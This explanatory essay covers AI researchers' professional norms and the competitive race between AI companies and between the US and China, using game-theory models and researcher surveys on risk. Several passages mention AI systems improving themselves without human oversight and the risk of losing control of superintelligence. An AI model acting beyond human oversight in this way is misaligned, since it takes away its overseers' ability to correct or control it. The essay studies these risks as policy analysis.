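# AI researchers' norms of responsible development and the pressure of national competition

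## What norms do scientists hold, and what race do they face?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect one another to test systems before releasing them, to be open about the dangers, and to build for everybody's benefit. Many of them also work for companies, and in countries, that are trying to outpace their rivals. Research on how they behave under that pressure draws on the sociology of science, the economics of competition and the history of earlier dangerous technologies.

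In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies wrote in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development, but no one promised in the statement to slow down first.

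### Values, norms, codes and laws

A value is something an individual researcher cares about, whether or not colleagues expect it, while a norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and enforce by approval or disapproval. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild* outlines the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and think others expect it of them. This condition makes norms fragile in a contest, because a researcher who stops believing that a rival laboratory will hold back may see no reason to hold back either, even if the researcher's values have not changed.

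A researcher may want to publish a new result because she thinks knowledge belongs to everyone, and the only penalty for going against that belief is a guilty conscience. Her colleagues may also expect her to publish, and think less of her or stop showing her their own work if she doesn't. A written code gives somebody the job of enforcing that expectation. Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, describe how major journals did this for transparency by requiring authors to deposit their data and code and disclose conflicts of interest as conditions of publication. Editors can now reject papers that colleagues could only have complained about. A law adds courts and penalties, and it binds people who never agreed with it.

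### Merton's four norms

The best-known list of scientists' norms comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) listed four: shared findings (which he called "communism", in quotation marks), universal standards, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Scientists had no written code, so he inferred the norms from what scientists did, what they wrote about the scientific spirit and what made them indignant. He thought young scientists learn the norms from example and sanctions until the norms become a kind of conscience.

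Under the norm of shared findings, a discovery belongs to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this norm. His example was the chemist Henry Cavendish, whom later writers blamed for leaving important discoveries unpublished, although he had nothing to gain by his silence. Commercial research follows the opposite rule, which Merton illustrated with an American court decision of 1897. Under that decision, an inventor's discovery is "his absolute property" and he may keep it from the public. Merton thought this view of technology was incompatible with the scientific one. An AI company that hides how it trained a model so that competitors cannot copy it violates Merton's norm, although the 1897 decision would allow it. National loyalty is another motive for secrecy, because a published method is as useful to a rival country as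 to a friendly one.

Under Merton's norm of universal standards, scientists should judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the nationality, race or religion of the person who makes it, and scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent. War badly strains this norm. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto, and in the quarrel that followed scientists on both sides accused the enemy's scientists of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton found some comfort in the episode, since people can condemn national bias only if they still hold the universal standard. He also saw that people call the same bias patriotism in other settings.

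In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main international AI conferences, published a handbook with a link to a broad database of entities under US sanctions. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database included dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and the handbook indicated that they and their collaborators could not take part. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of trampling on the academic community's "cooperative rules". The association also stopped funding Chinese scientists' attendance. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers had resigned in protest.

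NeurIPS (2026) apologised, saying that the link covered far more than the law required and blaming the error on a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes anyone on a narrower US list, because American law counts peer review and publishing as services and forbids American organisations to provide them to the people and institutions listed. The protest, which had Chinese money behind it as well as an appeal to scientific norms, got the mistake reversed but could not change the law.

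Merton distinguished disinterestedness from altruism. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. He thought fraud was rare because other experts could check the work, which gave scientists a selfish reason to behave well. If that is right, the norm depends on checking, and commercial secrecy weakens it even when everyone means well, because a scientist at one company cannot rerun an experiment that another company never published. Merton warned that experts abuse their authority when qualified peers lose control over them and their audience consists of laypeople. That is a fair description of a company announcing a secret model to customers and investors. National rivalry has a similar effect when it makes results secret or makes a scientist's standing depend on the country's success.

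Organised scepticism is the habit of suspending judgement until the evidence is in, even on matters that powerful institutions regard as settled. Merton thought that economic and political groups had overtaken the churches as its main opponents, often out of a vague fear that questions would upset the distribution of power. In AI, an employee who doubts that a product is safe also casts doubt on the employer's revenue, and a scientist who doubts that the rival country is about to take the lead questions the case for a national programme.

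A survey in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found small majorities of researchers committed to sharing, scepticism and universal standards. Support for disinterestedness was weaker, with a small majority saying that researchers should change their research interests to get funding. The sociologist Ian Mitroff found "counter-norms" among scientists of the Apollo moon programme, including secrecy to protect one's claim to a discovery. These findings concern what scientists approve of, and their conduct may differ. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* makes this point by quoting the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who called norms "standards by which actual behavior is judged". Still, the surveys suggest that employers and governments are not entirely to blame for secrecy and rivalry. Scientists already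 compete to be first, and Merton traced that competition to the norms themselves, which leave discoverers no property in their discoveries except credit.

A larger gap in Merton's list, for AI, is that none of the four norms tells a scientist to refrain from dangerous work. All four serve what he called the goal of science, the extension of certified knowledge, and somebody who openly published a reliable recipe for a weapon would satisfy them all. Merton later added a footnote saying that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into awareness of the social consequences of their work.

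### The Asilomar principles of 2017

AI researchers made one of the earliest attempts to fill that gap for their own field in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the conference. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled existing proposals, surveyed the attendees, had small groups rework the drafts and then kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on beneficial AI, so their agreement does not establish agreement across the field. Such a high threshold also favours principles vague enough for nearly everyone to accept.

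Three of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on racing. Under the research culture principle, researchers and developers should foster "cooperation, trust, and transparency". Under the race avoidance principle, teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under the common good principle, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Race avoidance is a modest demand, because two companies could develop AI as fast as they liked and still comply, provided neither skimped on safety.

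The principles had no legal force, and the researchers and ethicists who discussed them that summer knew it. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) found that everyone interviewed agreed with the research culture principle and that most of the doubts were about carrying it out. Susan Craw, a professor of computing, expected it to work better in universities than in companies. The philosopher Susan Schneider feared that some governments would ignore it. Another philosopher, Patrick Lin, saw a deeper problem, because "there is no AI community", only programmers, roboticists, statisticians and others with no common identity. His objection is serious if norms depend on what members of a group expect of each other.

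Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was the most hopeful. Avin argued that companies wanted skilled AI researchers so badly that researchers could make demands about openness and which projects they would work on, as well as about pay. Avin also thought that open publication already seemed to be becoming a norm among companies, putting pressure on the more secretive ones to follow. The argument about bargaining power holds only while skilled researchers are scarce and willing to bargain for more than salary.

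In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene argued for acting early. Greene observed that nobody yet knew which company or country would build powerful AI first, so nobody yet had a strong selfish reason to reject the idea that it belongs to everyone. Whoever gained that power might feel differently. Greene also called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness", which makes sense only if the racer expects a disproportionate share of the benefits.

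People can also race because they fear losing, even with no hope of a special prize. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quoted Elon Musk as saying that if a competitor races toward AI and you don't, "they will crush you".

### Companies against companies, countries against countries

From here on, "race" means a contest in which each developer speeds up or cuts precautions because it fears that a rival will get there first. That fear separates a race from ordinary competition. Two such races are under way in AI.

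One race is between frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of their time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta is also competing. These companies compete for customers, investment and scarce staff. The other race is between countries, above all the United States and China, where Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the leading developers. The countries are also competing for military and political power. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* described China as being in "an intensifying race" with the United States for the most advanced models.

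Competition between companies and competition between countries call for different remedies. Congress could pass a law that binds OpenAI and Anthropic equally, so neither would lose ground to the other by obeying it. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so restraint between them has to rest on agreements that each side can check, or on trust. The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other, because an American company can cite competition with China when it objects to a domestic rule.

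In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and gives the prospect of AI in the hands of authoritarian powers as a reason for building it at all. Anthropic's intended answer to the commercial problem is a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. That idea does not obviously apply to foreign governments, which Amodei discusses in terms of rivalry. Willison (2026) quotes his earlier warning that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US". China, for its part, has described the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

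### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. For example, two companies could each spend six more months testing a model. If both do, neither loses ground and the public gets safer products, but if only one does, its rival takes the customers. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests, and both end up selling models they would have preferred to test longer. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

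Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their account, responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security, assessing its effects on society, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. This takes time and money, and consumers who cannot judge how safe a complex model is will not reliably pay extra for safety.

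Their argument depends on two conditions. The first is that companies prefer a safer outcome, as the three believed many did. A company content to impose risks on the public does not face a collective action problem, and needs regulating for a different reason. The second is that being first brings a real advantage. They conceded that it may not, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They treated companies as purely profit-seeking to study a bad case, but said that they did not find this plausible and that talking about companies this way could help make it true.

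They also doubted that the race has a definite endpoint, and in 2019 they called the case for one speculative. The race might instead go on indefinitely, with each company trying to stay a little ahead. The strongest reason to expect an endpoint is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds more capable AI systems. A model helps design its successor, which is better at the same work and helps design the next one sooner. If each round is shorter than the last, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. The Asilomar principles had already asked for "strict safety and control measures" on such systems.

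On June 4, 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Axios reported that the company disclosed at the same time that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Writing code is only part of research, and the figure does not establish that AI can choose the right experiments or run the whole process unaided. But developers act on what they expect. If a company believes a rival is close to recursive self-improvement, it may think a six-month delay for testing would decide the race, whereas it could accept that delay if it expected the race to continue indefinitely.

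## Why might developers who care about safety still race?

A developer can sincerely want everyone to be careful and still choose to hurry. Its choice depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be, how much hurrying would help it win, and what it expects its rival to do. A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors work together.

### A game for two developers

Two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing what the other has chosen. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. If only one goes fast, it wins 90% of the time, so it can expect 9 and the careful developer can expect 1.

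Speed also brings a risk of disaster, which hurts both developers no matter who causes it. The risk is zero if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 20% if both are. Each developer's expected payoff is its expected share of the prize minus the risk multiplied by C, the weight it gives to disaster. At C = 10, a disaster is as bad as the whole prize is good, and at C = 40 it is four times as bad. The table shows the expected payoffs.

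| Its own choice and its rival's | C = 10 | C = 40 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast, rival careful | 7.5 | 3 | −6 |
| Careful, rival fast | −0.5 | −5 | −14 |
| Fast, rival fast | 3 | −3 | −15 |

At C = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (7.5 rather than 5) or fast (3 rather than −0.5). Both therefore go fast and get 3, when they could have had 5 by both being careful. Both want to avoid disaster, and they would sign an agreement to be careful if somebody could enforce it.

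At C = 40 the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A developer now does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful (5 rather than 3), and by going fast if it expects its rival to go fast (−3 rather than −5). The only reason to go fast is the suspicion that the rival will. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will be. In general, the threshold is 40/C − 0.5, so a developer needs to be 83% confident at C = 30 but only 17% confident at C = 60.

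If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 (C = 100), being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. A careful developer facing a fast one will probably lose the race, but going fast too would raise the risk of disaster from 15% to 20%. That adds 5 to its expected loss, while the better chance at the prize adds only 4 to its expected gain.

Switching from careful to fast always gains a developer 4 units of the prize. Against a careful rival, switching adds 15 percentage points of risk, so the temptation disappears once 0.15 × C exceeds 4, at a C of about 27. Against a fast rival, switching adds only 5 points, so C has to exceed 80.

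One developer that worries little is enough to start a race, even if the other does not want one. Suppose the more worried developer has C = 40 and knows that the other has C = 10. The less worried developer will go fast whatever the other does, so the more worried one does best by going fast too.

The result of the worked game depends heavily on the assumption that a second fast developer increases the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, studies a similar game without that assumption. Its players are two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, and the whole shared cost arises as soon as one of them speeds up. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from speeding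 up is larger than that cost, and a game of trust when it is smaller. The paper finds no case in which care is the best response to a racer. The same is true of the worked game if the risk is 15% with either one or two fast developers. A developer facing a racer then has the same expected loss whether it races or takes care, so it does better by racing, with a payoff of 5 rather than 1 before that loss, however large C is.

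*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) extended this reasoning to developers who are already racing and must decide when to deploy. If a disaster would ruin the winner and the loser alike, the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so its size deters nobody. Tan called the conditions under which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and found that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. The result assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing and that waiting offers no protection against a rival's mistakes. It fits a developer that believes its rival will deploy regardless well, but fits badly if a second rushed project adds danger of its own or if one side's restraint would affect what the other does.

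Public arguments for racing often assume a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable because a country that fell months behind on AGI could stay behind for good. In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher replies that building alone is tempting only while the chance of disaster is low enough. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone stops being tempting at a 10% chance of disaster, because nine victories in ten attempts would only offset the one disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also described the contest between countries as a "trust dilemma". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, added that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

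These replies are right that a race is not inevitable among developers who take disaster seriously, but they do not show that restraint is likely. In a stag hunt, both sides can still end up racing, and a fear like Aschenbrenner's, that a rival will secretly dash for the lead, would cause them to. Whether that fear is justified about China is a separate question.

### Racing to the Precipice

The worked game has two developers and two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams and any degree of caution. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works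 as intended, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

µ determines how much dropping precautions helps a team. When µ is large, differences in skill matter far more than anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and teams take no precautions at all.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity may come from a sincere belief that a rival would misuse the technology, so a team's high principles can make it less careful. Amodei's worry about AI in the hands of authoritarian powers would count as enmity here.

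Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The researchers thought this was close to the real situation in 2013. Suppose that all n teams have safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

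The other two cases give teams more information. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters, and the leader's safety level is that gap divided by the enmity, e. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

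Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never increases the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing so through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is then very unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

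*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also links racing to the number of competitors. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more companies shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

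The result about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it is a weak argument for secrecy. The teams in their model choose once and never meet again, so information cannot help them reach an agreement or notice when someone breaks it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Later research has also narrowed the result. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), making capabilities public lowers the risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

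### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues also asked what would make companies more willing to cooperate. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while still competing on everything else. They started from a two-by-two table like the one above and named five factors, one for the company's expectations and one for each of the four outcomes.

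| Factor | What helps cooperation | In the worked game at C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the rival will be careful | The probability assigned to a careful rival |
| Shared upside | A good result when both are careful | 5 |
| Low exposure | A small loss from being careful alone | −0.5 |
| Low advantage | A small gain from being fast alone | 7.5 |
| Shared downside | A bad result when both are fast | 3 |

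At C = 10, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by going fast, so preventing a race takes a change in the payoffs as well as trust. If a regulator fines every fast developer 3, going fast against a careful rival brings 4.5 instead of 7.5. That is less than the 5 from being careful, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A fine of 4 makes being careful the best choice whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues thought such incentives were the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they too profit from being early. Regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for them.

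They proposed four strategies, one of which is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation by correcting the idea that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. They warned that hostile talk about rivals can be self-fulfilling, because each side trusts the other less when it sees the other's trust fall.

Companies could also work together on shared research problems, such as building common safety datasets and tests, or defences against the misuse of AI-generated media. Joint work produces useful results and lets each company see what the others are doing, although it has to stay within competition law.

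They also recommended opening more of AI development to oversight, for instance by explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors or paying people to find flaws. Companies can open up in small steps, so that nobody risks much at once. Full openness would be unwise, since some systems are easy to misuse and some data are private.

The remaining strategy is to reward high standards and punish low ones. Colleagues can praise or criticise, customers and funders can choose which developers get their money, and governments can impose penalties. Suppliers could even offer careful developers early access to the newest computing hardware.

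The first three of these depend largely on what companies are willing to do, and accurate information can make a company less willing to cooperate. It may correctly conclude that being first is very valuable or that its rival is unreliable. Rewards and penalties are stronger because they work even on a company that trusts nobody, but someone must be able to impose them on every competitor, and nobody can do that across both the United States and China.

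### When could a country prefer to pause?

On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, a disaster is never worse than losing to a thoroughly hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −C. A winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

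The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the countries and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. Racing against a country that pauses improves the odds. Roussel and colleagues found four possible situations:

- **Preemption:** C is low and both countries race.
- **Trust:** each country pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it does not.
- **Safe harmony:** C is so high that both pause whatever the other does.
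- **Subversion:** the leading country pauses and the one behind races.

For two evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas put the change from preemption to trust at a C of about 1.6, and the change from trust to safe harmony at about 8.9. Since they measure C in multiples of the prize, the equivalent figures for the worked game are 2.7 and 8. The two models differ in their details but give roughly similar thresholds for how much worse than defeat a disaster has to seem. Reducing the winner's advantage to W = 0.7 also helps, because it lowers the thresholds from their formulas to about 0.8 and 5.9.

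Subversion arises only when one country is ahead. Suppose C = 3 and the leading country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. If both pause, the country behind has a 12% chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises that to 38%, which at C = 3 is worth the risk. Two evenly matched countries with the same C could have sustained a joint pause. An American lead over China would therefore not necessarily make restraint easier, because it would give the weaker side more reason to race.

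Roussel and colleagues concluded that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which they named as limitations. They assumed two countries, each acting as a single rational player and choosing once. Both countries know C and agree on it. The contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence, so the loser does not later build a dangerous system of its own.

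The definition of a pause matters at least as much. In the paper's equations, a pause is a slower and perfectly safe route to superintelligence, and one country still wins the prize at the end. A permanent ban would take the prize away from both. With W = 1, racing alone would then stay tempting until C reached about 5.7, compared with 1.6 under the paper's pause. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its equations somebody always wins, and a larger σ only makes skill and speed less decisive. The finding that uncertainty favours a pause is therefore weak evidence about a world in which both countries might fail.

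They argued that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, though they conceded that competition still dominates. They cited open letters by researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but none of it measures C, which is how a government would weigh a disaster against defeat by a rival. Most of the polling is also American. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even if C became high enough for both governments, they would be in the trust situation over most of the range, and would need some means of verification before either could safely pause.

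### Staff, doubt and repeated play

All these models represent a company or a country as a single decision-maker. In practice, executives, investors and researchers would each choose a different C, and the company's C results from their arguments. An employee with C = 100 at a company that acts on C = 10 cannot choose "careful" for the company, but she can object, refuse the work or leave. If enough valuable staff would quit over a rushed release, the threat of their leaving works like the fine in the worked game.

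Leaving can also add a competitor. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how senior researchers left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic, whose success with its model Claude then sped up the race they had partly hoped to moderate. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that an extra team would have this effect. Neither can show whether the departure did more harm than good, because a newcomer might also start the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for.

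Uncertainty about the risk can cause a race even between developers who care equally. Suppose both have C = 40, but one believes the risks are a third of those in the worked game. It expects going fast against a careful rival to bring 9 − 0.05 × 40 = 7, which is better than 5, so it goes fast in good conscience. The other developer still believes the higher figures, but it sees that its rival will not wait and goes fast too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that such disagreements are to be expected even among people who are trying to act responsibly. With several developers, the one with the most optimistic estimate may determine how fast they all go.

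Sharing evidence of danger ought to narrow these differences, but it can also spur competitors to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets others prepare defences, but because advanced projects find more dangers, it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a competitor may speed up in response. In the model, the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but, over a wide range of conditions, also makes each warning more likely to cause a competitor to speed up.

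Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding accepted that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. In Ding's model, if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though rivals chase it, so the model does not imply that laboratories should stay silent.

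Real developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes it easier to sustain safe development. A company may be careful now because cutting corners this year could lead its rivals to do the same next year. For this reason, Askell and colleagues thought that one-off games make the problem look harder than it is. Abraham and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition depends on how soon AGI might arrive. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries from racing. But if AGI could arrive in the next round, a country that breaks the agreement may win before anyone can punish it.

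Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can cause companies to deploy too early, but that companies may also wait out of self-interest, to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a race unfolds over time. Two companies that care only about profit continually adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. When it is moderate, the companies may settle into either racing or pacing, much as in a stag hunt. When it is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour pacing. Even companies that care only about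 profit can therefore slow down if the danger to their own business is large enough. However, the model leaves out one of the main temptations, which is to speed up by taking resources away from safety research.

Information has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*. Fudenberg and Koh also considered companies that see a rival's new model only when it is deployed, some time after it was built. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead in secret before its rival responds, and at intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain.

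## What do AI researchers say they value?

If a race depends on how much developers fear disaster and what they expect of each other, it would help to ask researchers about both. Surveys have mostly asked about their fears and very little about what they expect of their colleagues.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI or related subjects to an online repository since 2020, and got 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China.

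The paper came out in March 2026, but the survey answers date from June and July 2024, before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The team published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

### What worries researchers most

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The table lists the four most common worries and some others related to racing.

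| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Keeping AI under control and in line with human values | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |
| International competition or conflict | 0.2% |

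Fewer than ten of the 3,718 researchers mentioned rivalry between countries. They mentioned the power and motives of companies much more often, and a majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. These answers suggest that many researchers object to commercial pressure, but they don't show whether the same people would accept slower progress to escape it.

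Researchers were much more hopeful than the public. 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of British adults in an official 2023 survey, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. However, both groups put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime at the top when choosing from a list of possible harms. Tech Brew (2025) puts the researchers' figures at 77%, 65% and 59% respectively. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

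About half the researchers (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%), and also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Belief in powerful AI can therefore accompany either worry or a wish for speed, and convincing researchers that AGI is coming would not necessarily make them more cautious. The worried researchers and those who want speed may be different people, so the findings do not prove that fear makes anyone hurry.

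### The 3% figure

Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. This finding got the most attention. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, wrote an article about it called *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

The question asked for only one worry, so it cannot support that conclusion. A researcher who expects misinformation to do serious damage this year may name it first and still think there is a 10% chance of extinction later. Karanam accepted that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The categories for existential risk, control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to at most 12%, since some answers may have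 fallen into more than one. Extreme dangers were therefore the chief worry of a minority, but perhaps one three or four times as large as the 3% figure suggests.

In a different survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of them put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Across several versions of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

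Scientific American reported criticism that asking about extinction this way encourages people to fear it. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that the question treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods.

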